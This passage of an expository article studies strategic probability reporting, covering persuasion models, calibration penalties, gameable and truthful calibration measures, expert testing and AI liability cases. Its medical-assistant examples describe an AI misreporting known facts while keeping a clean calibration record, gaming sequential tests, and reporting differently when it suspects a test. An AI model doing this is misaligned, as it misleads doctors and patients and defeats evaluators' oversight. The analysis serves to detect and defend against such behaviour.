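| "50%" for 60 patients, "0%" for 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 60 |
| "30%" for everyone | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| "50%" for everyone | 0.20 | 0.25 | 100, if believed |

The records contradict only the claim in the last row. The Brier score also penalises the vagueness in the second and third rows, so an assistant trained on it would have a reason to disclose what it knows. But an outsider who sees a score of 0.15 can't tell whether the assistant held something back or knew only the blood test result.

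### How a penalty makes claims believable

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the source cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. Without that assumption, the assistant could move a few more healthy patients into the "50%" group and earn more fees. A doctor who expected this would stop treating anyone in that group.

Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, replace the assumption with a penalty for miscalibration. They imagine a platform whose customers see its forecasts but not the algorithm behind them. They measure the distance between each forecast and what is true of the cases it covers, and the penalty is λ times the average distance. For yes-or-no events, with the simplest measure of distance, this is λ times the calibration error.

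Each fee in the kidney example counts as 1. Saying "50%" about one more healthy patient adds half a patient's worth of miscalibration, which carries a penalty of λ/2. If the doctor treats patients in this group with probability β, the extra report earns β in fees on average. The assistant therefore has no reason to make that report if β is at most λ/2.

When λ is zero, false reports carry no penalty, so the assistant would make whichever claim led to the most treatment about every patient, and the doctor treats nobody. At λ = 1, the doctor can treat half of the patients reported at 50%, or 30 in all. This is reasonable because the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating at exactly 50%. From λ = 2 upwards, the doctor can treat all 60. The company earns more as the penalty rises, although it never incurs the penalty.

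A low penalty can also make the claims more extreme. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, of every eight products, three are good, four are poor and one is awful. The customer gains 1 from buying a good product, loses 1 from a poor one and loses 2 from an awful one. The platform earns 1 per sale.

| | λ up to 1.25 | λ of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended products | 3 good, 1 poor, 1 awful | 3 good, 3 poor |
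| Claimed chance that a recommended product is good | 60% | 50% |
| Other products | 3 poor | 1 poor, 1 awful |
| Chance that the customer buys a recommended product | 0.8λ | 100% |
| Miscalibration from each extra recommendation | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the reason for the difference. The further apart the platform's two claims are, the more miscalibration it creates by moving a product from one group to the other. When the penalty is weak, the platform is credible only if its claims are that far apart. At λ = 1, the platform sells four products in eight with the more extreme claims, because customers buy 80% of the five it recommends. With the milder claims, it would sell only three, because customers would buy half of the six it recommended.

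With a strong penalty, the platform sells six of every eight products, twice as many as it would if it revealed which were good. The penalty applies to false claims, and "this product has a 50% chance of being good" is accurate for those six because half of them are good. So a strong penalty makes the platform's claims believable without making it disclose everything it knows.

However high the penalty, there is still a "babbling" equilibrium, in which customers ignore whatever the platform announces. Guo and Shmaya find this implausible when the penalty is high, because a customer who unexpectedly heard that a product was certainly good should conclude that the platform would not risk the claim unless it were nearly true. They prove that if customers reason this way, and even small gaps are penalised in proportion to their size, only the calibrated claims that are best for the platform survive.

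### When the best claim overshoots the truth

The shape of the penalty matters too. Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, small misstatements cost very little, so a source that gains from each sale would always stretch "50%" slightly. Guo and Shmaya work out what happens when the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected penalty for a misreport under the logarithmic rule. If customers need a 50% chance to buy, the platform describes a group with exactly that chance as having a chance of

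$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1/\lambda}$$

The reported probability is about 70% at λ = 2 and 55% at λ = 10. Customers are not fooled, because in equilibrium they know that "70%" means 50%. The source overstates by enough that exaggerating further is not worthwhile.

Guo and Shmaya checked whether a real forecast was well calibrated. The property website Redfin labels some listings "hot homes", which it defines as having at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 homes in Cook County, Illinois, that Redfin labeled hot over two weeks in March 2018. Only 53.1% had an accepted offer in time. If each home had at least a 70% chance, the probability of a figure this low would be below 1 in 10,000.

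They present this as an example of overshooting, but the data can't show why the claim was too high. Redfin's algorithm might simply have been overconfident. The homes also came from one county in the same two weeks, so a slow local market could have affected many of them at once, which the significance test doesn't account for. The check does show that outsiders can test a secret algorithm's claims by counting outcomes.

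### Penalties for each separate lie

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a different penalty, which depends on the gap between each claim and what the source privately knows. This penalty could come from random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying.

To see how it works, take the cheap-talk model with a bias of b and add a penalty of k times the squared misstatement. If the source's credence is p, it claims q and the listener ends up believing a, its loss is

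$$(a-p-b)^2 + k(q-p)^2$$

With b = 0.12 and k = 1, Kartik's equations have a solution in which a source with a credence of 50% claims about 62%, and one with 80% claims about 92%. The listener knows this and subtracts the exaggeration. The source can't gain by telling the truth, because if it honestly said "50%", the listener would believe about 38%.

A source can't claim more than 100%, so every source with a credence above about 83% claims 100%, and the listener estimates about 92% for all of them. Raising k to 4 shrinks the usual exaggeration to three points, and sources start claiming 100% only at a credence of about 95%. Even under the weaker penalty, the listener learns far more than from cheap talk, which at this bias can reveal only which of two intervals the credence falls in. As k grows, the source's reports approach its true credence.

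Guo and Shmaya explain why their model does not lead to full disclosure. In Kartik's main model, the source has to name a value, so it can avoid the penalty only by revealing what it knows. An assistant that knows a patient is healthy but reports a 50% chance of illness would be penalized for the 50-point gap. In Guo and Shmaya's model, it faces no penalty as long as half of the patients it reports at 50% are sick.

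Kartik's penalty is much harder to impose on probability reports. An auditor who has only reports and outcomes can check whether half the patients reported at 50% were sick. But the auditor can't penalise each departure from the source's credence without knowing what that credence was.

### Passing a calibration test

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet model a source that issues a forecast every day and a listener who compares past forecasts with outcomes. While the source passes this test, the listener treats its forecasts as the true probabilities. When it fails, the listener chooses an action that harms the source until it passes again. If this punishment is severe enough, the source does best by staying calibrated in the long run.

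Suppose a source knows the true daily probabilities and the underlying process has stable long-run statistics. The source can still pass a calibration test if it merges cases with different probabilities and announces their average, but it can't pass with forecasts that are sharper than its knowledge. Choosing the best way to merge cases is the same problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow study. The test therefore replaces their assumption that the source is bound to its reporting rule.

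Jain and Perchet's example is an app that forecasts whether a market will be in a high or low state. Each day, it knows whether the chance of a high state is 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation but reduce how long users pay for further information. The app does best by forecasting 15% and 85%.

To stay calibrated, the app has to mix days with different chances under the same forecast. It can't just move every forecast ten points towards the middle, because the market is in a high state on 95% of the days when the app's own estimate is 95%, and reporting "85%" on all of those days would fail the test. Instead, when its estimate is 95%, it reports "85%" on eight days in nine and "15%" on the ninth. Users as a group receive accurate but vague forecasts, but a user who opens the app on that ninth day is told "15%" when the app's own estimate is 95%.

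Calibration gives the listener some protection. Jain and Perchet prove that someone who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as they would by repeating any single action. The doctor in the kidney example gets only this minimum, making as many errors as they would by never treating anyone.

Real tests have to allow some error, and a biased source can exploit that allowance. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out the best forecasts for a biased source that is allowed a small calibration error and whose listener trusts every number. When the source's payoff depends only on the forecast, it overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and stays calibrated in between. In the kidney example, each 0.01 of permitted error lets the company add two patients in 100 to the "50%" group. With an allowance of 0.05, the doctor treats 70 patients in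 100. With 0.20, the doctor treats everyone. The RLCR model described earlier had an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, so a test lenient enough to pass it there would not restrain the company.

*Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) finds that a source whose listeners learn from limited samples may reveal more than Kamenica and Gentzkow's source would. It may also reveal less, even when the source and its listeners want the same thing, because actions tailored to precise advice can go badly wrong when listeners make mistakes.

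### What AI providers pay for false claims

These models represent the penalty as a number, but for a company that sells an AI system, the penalty would have to come from liability, audits or lost reputation.

Regulators have acted against inflated claims about accuracy. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's final order of August 2025 requires Workado to have evidence for any such claim, notify customers and file compliance reports for four years. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

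In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI-written patient summaries to hospitals. The company had advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general called the figures likely inaccurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company denied wrongdoing, and the settlement involved no payment.

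In both cases, as in the Redfin check, someone compared an advertised rate with a measured or suspected one. But the rates described whole products, so a regulator could enforce them strictly and a model could still output "95%" confidence for answers that are right 70% of the time.

Companies can also be liable for single answers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a Canadian case from February 2024, in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same position in guidance of November 2026, which also covers tools bought from an outside provider, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand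 businesses* (2026). When a business uses a bought tool, the cost of liability falls first on that business, so the developer has a reason to improve calibration only if such businesses pass the cost on or choose better calibrated models.

A general warning creates a much weaker incentive. In April 2026 the AGCM, Italy's competition authority, accepted commitments from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to display permanent notices about hallucinations. The authority found no infringement and imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The notice is the same whether a model's answer gives a probability of 60% or 99%, so it adds no penalty for overstating.

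An audit could target stated confidence directly. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) models listeners who learn from an audited record how tightly a source is bound to its announced rule. It assumes that the records are authentic, that the outcome of every case is known and that the source can't influence the sample. Redfin's public labels came close to meeting these conditions. Private conversations with a medical assistant don't, because outsiders see neither the reports nor what happened to the patients. They would have to use test cases instead, and a model that recognised the test could answer differently.

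Reputation depends on users noticing errors, which is easier when claims are extreme. Guo and Shmaya give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel fewer than 1% of bookings. If a host cancels on two independent customers, the label looks doubtful, since a 1% cancellation rate would produce this only once in 10,000 such pairs. A doctor who sees two "99%" diagnoses fail has good reason to distrust the assistant for the same reason. Two failed "70%" diagnoses are weaker evidence, because they would happen by chance 9% of the time.

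Some evidence suggests that reputation restrains companies. Guo and Shmaya cite research finding that small and independent hotels are more likely to manipulate reviews than branded chains, which have more to lose. But companies mostly face liability or damage to their reputation for claims that turn out to be wrong. The assistant that says "50%" about 60 patients is right about the group, so a doctor who checked its record would find no fault with it.

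## Does a good calibration record show that a source is truthful?

A calibration record contains a source's reports and the outcomes, but not the source's credences. An assistant can therefore report 50% for patients it knows are healthy and still have a perfect record. The assistant whose maker earned treatment fees did this, and it had a stake in what the doctor believed. A source with no such stake can still have a reason to misreport if someone rewards it for its record, because false reports often produce a better record than truthful ones.

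### Truthful reports can look miscalibrated

Suppose one patient has a 1/3 chance of kidney disease and another has a 2/3 chance, independently, and the assistant's credences are exactly right. If it reports them, each report goes into its own bin with a single outcome. The gap between report and outcome in the first patient's bin is 1/3 if the patient is healthy and 2/3 if sick, which averages 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The second bin has the same average, so the expected calibration error averages about 0.44.

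If the assistant says 50% for both, they share a bin. With probability 5/9, exactly one of them is sick and the gap is zero. Otherwise, both are sick or both are healthy, and the gap is 1/2. The expected error is 4/9 × 1/2 = 0.22, half that of the truthful reports.

Adding more patients shrinks both errors but doesn't remove the advantage. Suppose 1,000 patients have chances of disease spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the reports are sorted into ten bins. A source that reports every chance exactly has about 100 outcomes in each bin, and luck produces an average gap of about three percentage points. A source that says 50% for everyone has all 1,000 outcomes in one bin, where luck produces a gap of about one point. Even a source that always said 51% would usually look better calibrated than the truthful one.

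Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that all previously known calibration measures have this weakness. Replacing every report with the average of the reports never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

A source that learns each outcome before making its next report can also correct its calibration record as it goes. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that is easy to adapt to a clinic. Patients arrive in groups of three. The first has a 50% chance of disease, and the assistant knows that the second is healthy and the third is sick. The truthful reports are 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 groups, the number of sick patients among those reported at 50% typically differs from 50 by about four, so the calibration error averages about 0.013.

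A strategic assistant waits to learn whether the first patient is sick. If so, it reports 50% for the second patient, whom it knows to be healthy. If not, it reports 50% for the third, whom it knows to be sick. Exactly half of the patients reported at 50% are then sick, so the calibration error is zero. But one patient in three gets a false report, and the average Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

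### Making the measure roughly truthful

Haghtalab and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in every existing calibration measure they examined, leaving aside proper scoring rules. The gaps arise even without a contrived sequence of events. One of the measures, smooth calibration error, judges nearby reports together by replacing bins with weights that change gradually along the scale. For any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a truthful source's total error on this measure grows with the square root of the number of reports. The total grows far more slowly under another strategy.

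Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is to compute smooth calibration error on a random subset of the reports, with each report having a 50% chance of inclusion, and to average over all possible subsets. A false report that would offset an earlier error due to chance now does so only in the subsets that include both reports. They prove that a truthful source's expected penalty is then at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve. Misreporting may still lower the expected penalty, but by no more than that factor.

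Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure can be exactly truthful for reports made in sequence if it also separates calibrated sources from miscalibrated ones in large samples. Suppose a source truthfully reports a 50% chance of heads for each of ten coin tosses, then 100% for each of ten events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten tosses land tails, which makes the source look badly miscalibrated. If it then falsely reported 50% for the certain events, exactly half of the twenty events given 50% would happen. A measure that ignores order and gives better scores to records that look calibrated must therefore score this lie above the truth. A longer argument covers measures that take order into account.

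The gain from misreporting can be tiny, though. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure that ignores any calibration error small enough to be due to chance and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. Under this measure, the proportion by which misreporting can lower the expected penalty shrinks almost exponentially with the number of reports.

A doctor may also want a low error to mean that acting on the reports was safe. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) study measures that limit every listener's regret, which is how much better the listener would have done by acting on the overall frequency each time. They prove that such a measure can't be even roughly truthful for all sequences if it also gives a low error to someone who says 50% about fair coins. This is because decisions flip at a threshold, so a tiny change in a report can have a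 large effect.

The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects each true probability, so that probabilities rarely equal a threshold exactly. For each possible cut-off, Qiao and Zhao's own measure adds up outcome minus report over all reports at or below it. The measure then takes the total furthest from zero and again averages over random selections. If the events are independent, it is truthful up to a constant factor even without the noise.

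### An exactly truthful measure for a batch

If the source has to make all its reports before seeing any outcome, and the events are independent, exact truthfulness becomes possible. Hartline and colleagues pick a cut-off s at random between 0 and 1 and split the reports into those below s and the rest. For N reports qᵢ with outcomes yᵢ, the error is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{q_i<s}(q_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{q_i\ge s}(q_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

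averaged over all cut-offs. If the true probabilities are pᵢ, the expected error has two parts. One is the same formula with pᵢ in place of yᵢ, which is zero for truthful reports and never negative. The other is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

which the source can't change.

Ordinary calibration error averages the outcomes within each bin, so a source can make good and bad luck cancel by merging bins. This formula instead squares each bin's total and adds the results. Because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, luck contributes the same expected amount however the source groups its reports.

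For the two patients with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, truthful reports have an expected error of (2/9 + 2/9)/4 = 0.111, all of it due to luck. Reporting 50% for both gives the same expected error, because one report is too high by as much as the other is too low. Truthful reports do better if the grader draws the patients at random and each is equally likely to be of either type. Half the time both patients are then the same type, so the misstatements add up, which raises the expected error of reporting 50% to 0.125.

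Many questions have more than two possible answers, and a source often states its confidence only in the one it names. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a truthful measure for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when a grader applies it to that confidence, because the source also chooses which answer to name. Suppose three diagnoses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. For a single patient, if the source names the first with 50% confidence, its expected squared error is 0.25. If it names the second with 34% confidence and gives the others 33% each, its expected squared error falls to 0.21.

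A small extra penalty for wrong answers removes this incentive. A bonus for right answers has the same effect in RLCR, the training method described earlier, and for a single question the corrected error equals one minus the RLCR reward. Lu and colleagues also compared many versions of an image classifier, using either 5 or 2,000 bins. Changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between calibration and predictive quality under the usual confidence error, but not under their truthful errors.

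### Why a truthful calibration measure is still not a scoring rule

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score is truthful too, but it measures more than calibration. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the difference with a town where it rains every other day. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The refinement part is the variance of the weather among days with the same forecast, which is low when the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

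| Forecast on wet days / dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every forecast in the middle row is closer to the truth than its counterpart in the bottom row, and the Brier score is better, but calibration is worse. A calibration measure must approach zero for every calibrated source as the sample grows, including the one that forecasts 50% every day, but the Brier score stays at 0.25 for that source.

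A truthful calibration measure therefore removes the reward for lying but gives little reward for detailed reports. Suppose a grader draws 1,000 patients at random, and each is equally likely to have a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of disease. Truthful reports have an expected Brier score of 0.222, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% for every patient. On Hartline and colleagues' measure, the expected errors are about 0.00022 and 0.00025, a difference smaller than the random variation in the result. Jain and Perchet showed that an informed source can pass a calibration test while withholding much of what it knows.

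### Passing without knowing anything

A source that knows only the overall rate of disease can look perfectly calibrated on a batch of cases by reporting that rate for every case. A source that forecasts cases in sequence can look calibrated without knowing the rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomise can bring its forecasts arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes are.

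The forecaster has to randomise because an adversary who could predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then miss by at least 50 percentage points. When the forecaster randomises, the adversary can't use this strategy, because it has to choose the weather before the forecaster draws the forecast.

One simple method keeps a tally for each whole percentage the forecaster can announce. Suppose that days with a 40% forecast have had three more wet days than expected, and days with a 41% forecast one fewer. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/4 and 41% with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen the first tally and improve the second, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains. Such a pair of neighbours always exists unless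 some tally is already balanced, because days with a 0% forecast can only have had too much rain and days with a 100% forecast too little. A finer scale makes the long-run error smaller.

Measuring calibration with another scoring rule doesn't help show whether a source is truthful. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that forecasts calibrated in the usual sense are also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule.

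*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the result from calibration to any test that reaches its verdict in finite time and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The argument treats the test as a game in which nature picks the probabilities and the forecaster picks the forecasts. A forecaster who knew nature's choice could report it and would be likely to pass. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, a forecaster who doesn't know nature's choice can do equally well with some random mixture of forecasts. That mixture is likely to pass on every possible sequence of outcomes.

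Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example that needs no theorem. A tester asks for a probability for every possible sequence of ten coin tosses, and passes anyone who gives the actual sequence a higher probability than the 1/1,024 that a fair coin implies. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, assigns it zero probability and gives each of the others 1/1,023. The forecaster fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. This strategy works because passing depends only on whether the forecaster's probability exceeds 1/1,024, not on by how much. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster would nearly always gain about 0.001 but occasionally lose an infinite amount.

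These results mean that passing a calibration test can't rule out ignorance, even over a very long record, though they don't suggest that language models use such methods. They also assume that the forecaster knows the test. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, describes an agent that knows the test but nothing about the data. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, found a test that informed forecasters pass and ignorant ones can't be sure of passing. But it requires the forecaster to provide a complete theory, including forecasts for histories that never happen, and its basic form also requires an infinite run of outcomes.

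### Ways to expose ignorance

Testing a forecaster is much easier when there is a rival to compare it with. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, within a fixed time and to any desired precision. If A knows them and B is bluffing, there is at most a 5% chance that B's forecasts give the actual outcomes at least 20 times the probability that A's do, however B chooses them. The comparison identifies an expert only if one of the two is informed, so it is of little use for two models with the same gaps in their knowledge.

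A tester can also restrict the theories that forecasters may propose. Suppose everyone accepts that the chance of rain is the same every day. A forecaster then has to name one number at the start and keep it, so an ignorant one can only guess. Pomatto proves that a restriction works when a learner who starts out unsure which permitted theory is right, and updates by Bayes' rule, could end up making forecasts far from those of every permitted theory. The best test then compares the forecaster with such a learner.

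In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) allow only theories that a forecaster can learn from data. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will know enough to make a sharp prediction. An informed forecaster passes, and an ignorant one can't manipulate the test. But someone has to know enough about the subject to justify the restriction.

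Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, whose refinement component penalizes forecasters who achieve calibration by hedging, without separating rainy days from dry ones. But no single Brier score can serve as the threshold for expertise, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. A forecaster can also beat a rival's score without expertise. Foster and Hart show that someone who knows nothing about the weather can take a rival's miscalibrated forecasts, replace each with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast, and get a better score in the long run.

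Another approach is to offer a contract that only experts would accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, prove that this is impossible if experts differ from charlatans only in what they already believe, but partly possible if experts can learn more. Suppose an event has a chance of either 25% or 75%, and an expert can run a study, at a cost of 5, that points to the right figure three times in four. The contract pays 45, but the forecaster must name the less likely outcome, either the event or its absence, and loses 100 if the named outcome occurs.

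A charlatan who thinks both outcomes equally likely expects 45 − 50 = −5 and refuses. An expert who runs the study loses the 100 only 37.5% of the time, so expects 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5. But a charlatan who is convinced the event has a 30% chance expects 45 − 30 = 15 and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and turn away every charlatan.

### Wanting to look well informed

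An informed source may also misreport to look informed. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who cares only about seeming to have accurate information. The listener judges the expert by comparing the report with what happens, and the expert typically does best by not reporting truthfully.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. Half of all assistants read scans perfectly and half read them at random, and no assistant knows which kind it is. An assistant that reads a scan as "sick" should have a credence of 25% that the patient has the disease, because the disease is rare and most "sick" readings are mistakes. After a "healthy" reading, its credence should be about 4%. A doctor who expects truthful reports can therefore infer from a report of 25% that the assistant read the scan as "sick". If that reading turns out to be wrong, the doctor knows that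 the assistant reads at random, and if it turns out to be right, the doctor thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the assistant reads perfectly.

An assistant that has read "sick" can therefore expect a reputation of 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.17 if it says "25%", and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 if it says "4%". It does better to say "4%", even though it gains nothing from the patient's treatment. A doctor who expects this learns nothing from "4%", because the assistant would say it after either reading. In this example, the incentive to say "4%" after reading "sick" disappears when more than one patient in four has the disease, because a "sick" reading is then more likely to be right than wrong.

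When the evidence can take a wider range of values, the expert in the model in *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) can credibly convey which way it points but not how strongly, and uses at most two messages. *Looking into Crystal Balls* found in a laboratory experiment that misreporting was pervasive even when, in theory, truthful reporting could be an equilibrium.

The Brier score doesn't create this incentive, because it scores the reported probability, not what that probability reveals about the source's skill. Training could create it if a human rater sees the outcome and rewards answers that look expert in hindsight.

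### From tests to use

Even if a source's good calibration record reflects truthful reports, the source may be poorly calibrated on new cases. The earlier assistant, which sees only a blood test and says "50%" after every positive result, was calibrated where 30 in 100 patients were sick. Where 15 in 100 are sick, 29% of those who test positive have the disease, so the same report is 21 points too high. A model can also remain miscalibrated on unfamiliar questions after training, as the RLCR model did.

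A model may also report differently when it thinks someone is scoring it. Recent language models often suspect that they are being tested, so a calibration record from tests may show only how they report when they suspect a test.

The earlier formula for a source with a bonus β for sounding sure shows how much its reports could differ between tests and use. If the source has credence p and assigns probability c to a Brier penalty being applied, its best report is p + β/(2c). With β = 0.02, a source for which c is 90% in tests and 10% in use would report a credence of 70% as 71% in tests and 80% in use. Adding test questions would measure the one-point exaggeration in tests more precisely but would not reveal the ten-point exaggeration in use.

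This calculation applies only to a model that takes its grader into account, as the late o3 snapshot described earlier seemed to do, and that can tell tests from real use. A model that suspects a test equally often in both has the same incentive in both, so suspicion alone doesn't make its calibration record worthless. A grader who can learn the outcomes of real cases can make tests and real use harder to tell apart by scoring a random sample of those cases.

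## What should a listener infer when the source's incentives are unknown or hostile?

A doctor who asks a medical assistant about kidney disease usually doesn't know what its training rewarded, or whether its maker sells kidney tests. An answer of "90%" could be a truthful report, a habit or a sales pitch. The doctor can still learn from it by treating it as evidence about the patient, and not as a probability to copy. Its weight depends on how much more likely the assistant was to give this answer if the claim is true than if it is false:

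$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{report})} \;=\; \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose the doctor starts with a 50% probability that a patient is sick and thinks the assistant is either honest or inflating. An honest assistant is calibrated and reports "90%" and "10%" equally often, so it reports "90%" for nine in ten sick patients and one in ten healthy ones. An inflating assistant has no information about the patients and reports "90%" for all of them, much like the small models that report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

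If there is an 80% chance that the source is honest, it says "90%" about a sick patient with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92, and about a healthy patient with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. A doctor who hears "90%" should therefore put the probability of sickness at 0.92/(0.92 + 0.28) ≈ 0.77. Only an honest source says "10%", so the doctor can take that answer to mean a 10% chance that the patient is sick.

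The report also changes the doctor's trust, meaning the probability the doctor assigns to the source being honest. Honest sources say "90%" half the time and inflating ones always do, so hearing "90%" lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. Hearing "10%" raises trust to 1. If the assistant says "90%" about five unrelated patients in a row, trust falls to 0.11 before the doctor learns any of their outcomes.

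For an initial trust of λ, a report of "90%" supports a probability of (1 − 0.1λ)/(2 − λ).

| Trust before the report | Probability of disease after "90%" | Trust after "90%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A doctor who knows only that the chance of honesty is between 0.5 and 0.9 still knows that the answer is between 0.63 and 0.83.

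### Rules that take the report as sincere

A listener can apply Bayes' rule in full only if they know how likely every possible report is when the claim is true and when it is false. Few people have these numbers, so statisticians and philosophers have looked for shortcuts. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, considered a decision maker who hears probabilities from several experts. If the decision maker specifies only the average reports they expect, and the updating rule must meet a consistency condition, Bayes' theorem leads to a weighted average of everyone's probabilities, including the decision maker's own. If the experts' reports are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim, it leads to a formula that multiplies them instead.

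Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a multiplying rule that they call Upco. A listener with credence p who learns that someone else's credence is q moves to

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

Upco, a rule for combining probabilities, has an advantage over averaging when two people reach the same conclusion independently. For example, a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage might ask an equally qualified colleague, who works it out independently and is 96% sure. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague agrees. Upco raises it to 99.9%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes Upco as adding the other person's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances.

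All this assumes that the other person has evidence and reports it sincerely. Easwaran and colleagues restrict their rule, Upco, to people the listener considers "epistemically responsible", and they assume such people report what they believe. *Combining Expert Judgments* likewise proves that a listener should multiply their own prior by an expert's probability, but only if the expert is calibrated. With a prior of 50%, Upco returns exactly the number reported, so the doctor who hears "90%" would believe 90%, even though the mixture of honest and inflating sources supports only 77%.

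Easwaran and colleagues offer a correction for optimistic sources. The listener picks a break-even point, such as 60%, and treats a report at that level as no evidence either way. This works for a source that has real information and inflates all its reports. It fails in the doctor's problem, because no single break-even point fits both reports. Setting it at 73% correctly turns "90%" into 77%, but it also turns "10%" into 4%, although "10%" needs no correction. The doctor has to go back to the likelihoods, which can reflect any motive.

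### A source that wants the listener to be wrong

The inflating source has no information to hide, but a hostile source might have the same information as an honest one and reverse it, saying "10%" when its credence is 90% and "90%" when its credence is 10%. If the doctor gives honesty an 80% chance and expects a hostile source to reverse every report, the doctor should infer a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 from "90%" and 0.26 from "10%". Neither report now proves honesty or even changes the doctor's trust, because both kinds of source say "90%" equally often. The doctor can tell them apart only by comparing their reports with outcomes.

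A hostile source is harmless if the doctor knows it is hostile and can predict how it misreports. If it reverses every report, saying "90%" when it believes 10%, the doctor can reverse them back and learn as much as from an honest source. If it reverses a share r of its reports at random, the doctor should read "90%" as a probability of 0.9 − 0.8r. At r = 0.5 this is 0.5, the doctor's starting point, so a hostile source does best to reverse half its reports at random, which makes them uninformative.

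When the doctor thinks the assistant is more likely to be hostile than honest, a hostile assistant can reverse just enough of its reports that, across both kinds of assistant, "90%" is equally common among sick and healthy patients. The doctor then learns nothing from the assistant, even though it may well be honest.

### Credibility built up and then spent

Hostile sources may also tell the truth for a long time. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another party whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so the other party benefits from building a reputation by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. In the model, a hostile adviser builds this reputation with truthful reports and can then benefit from exploiting it with false ones.

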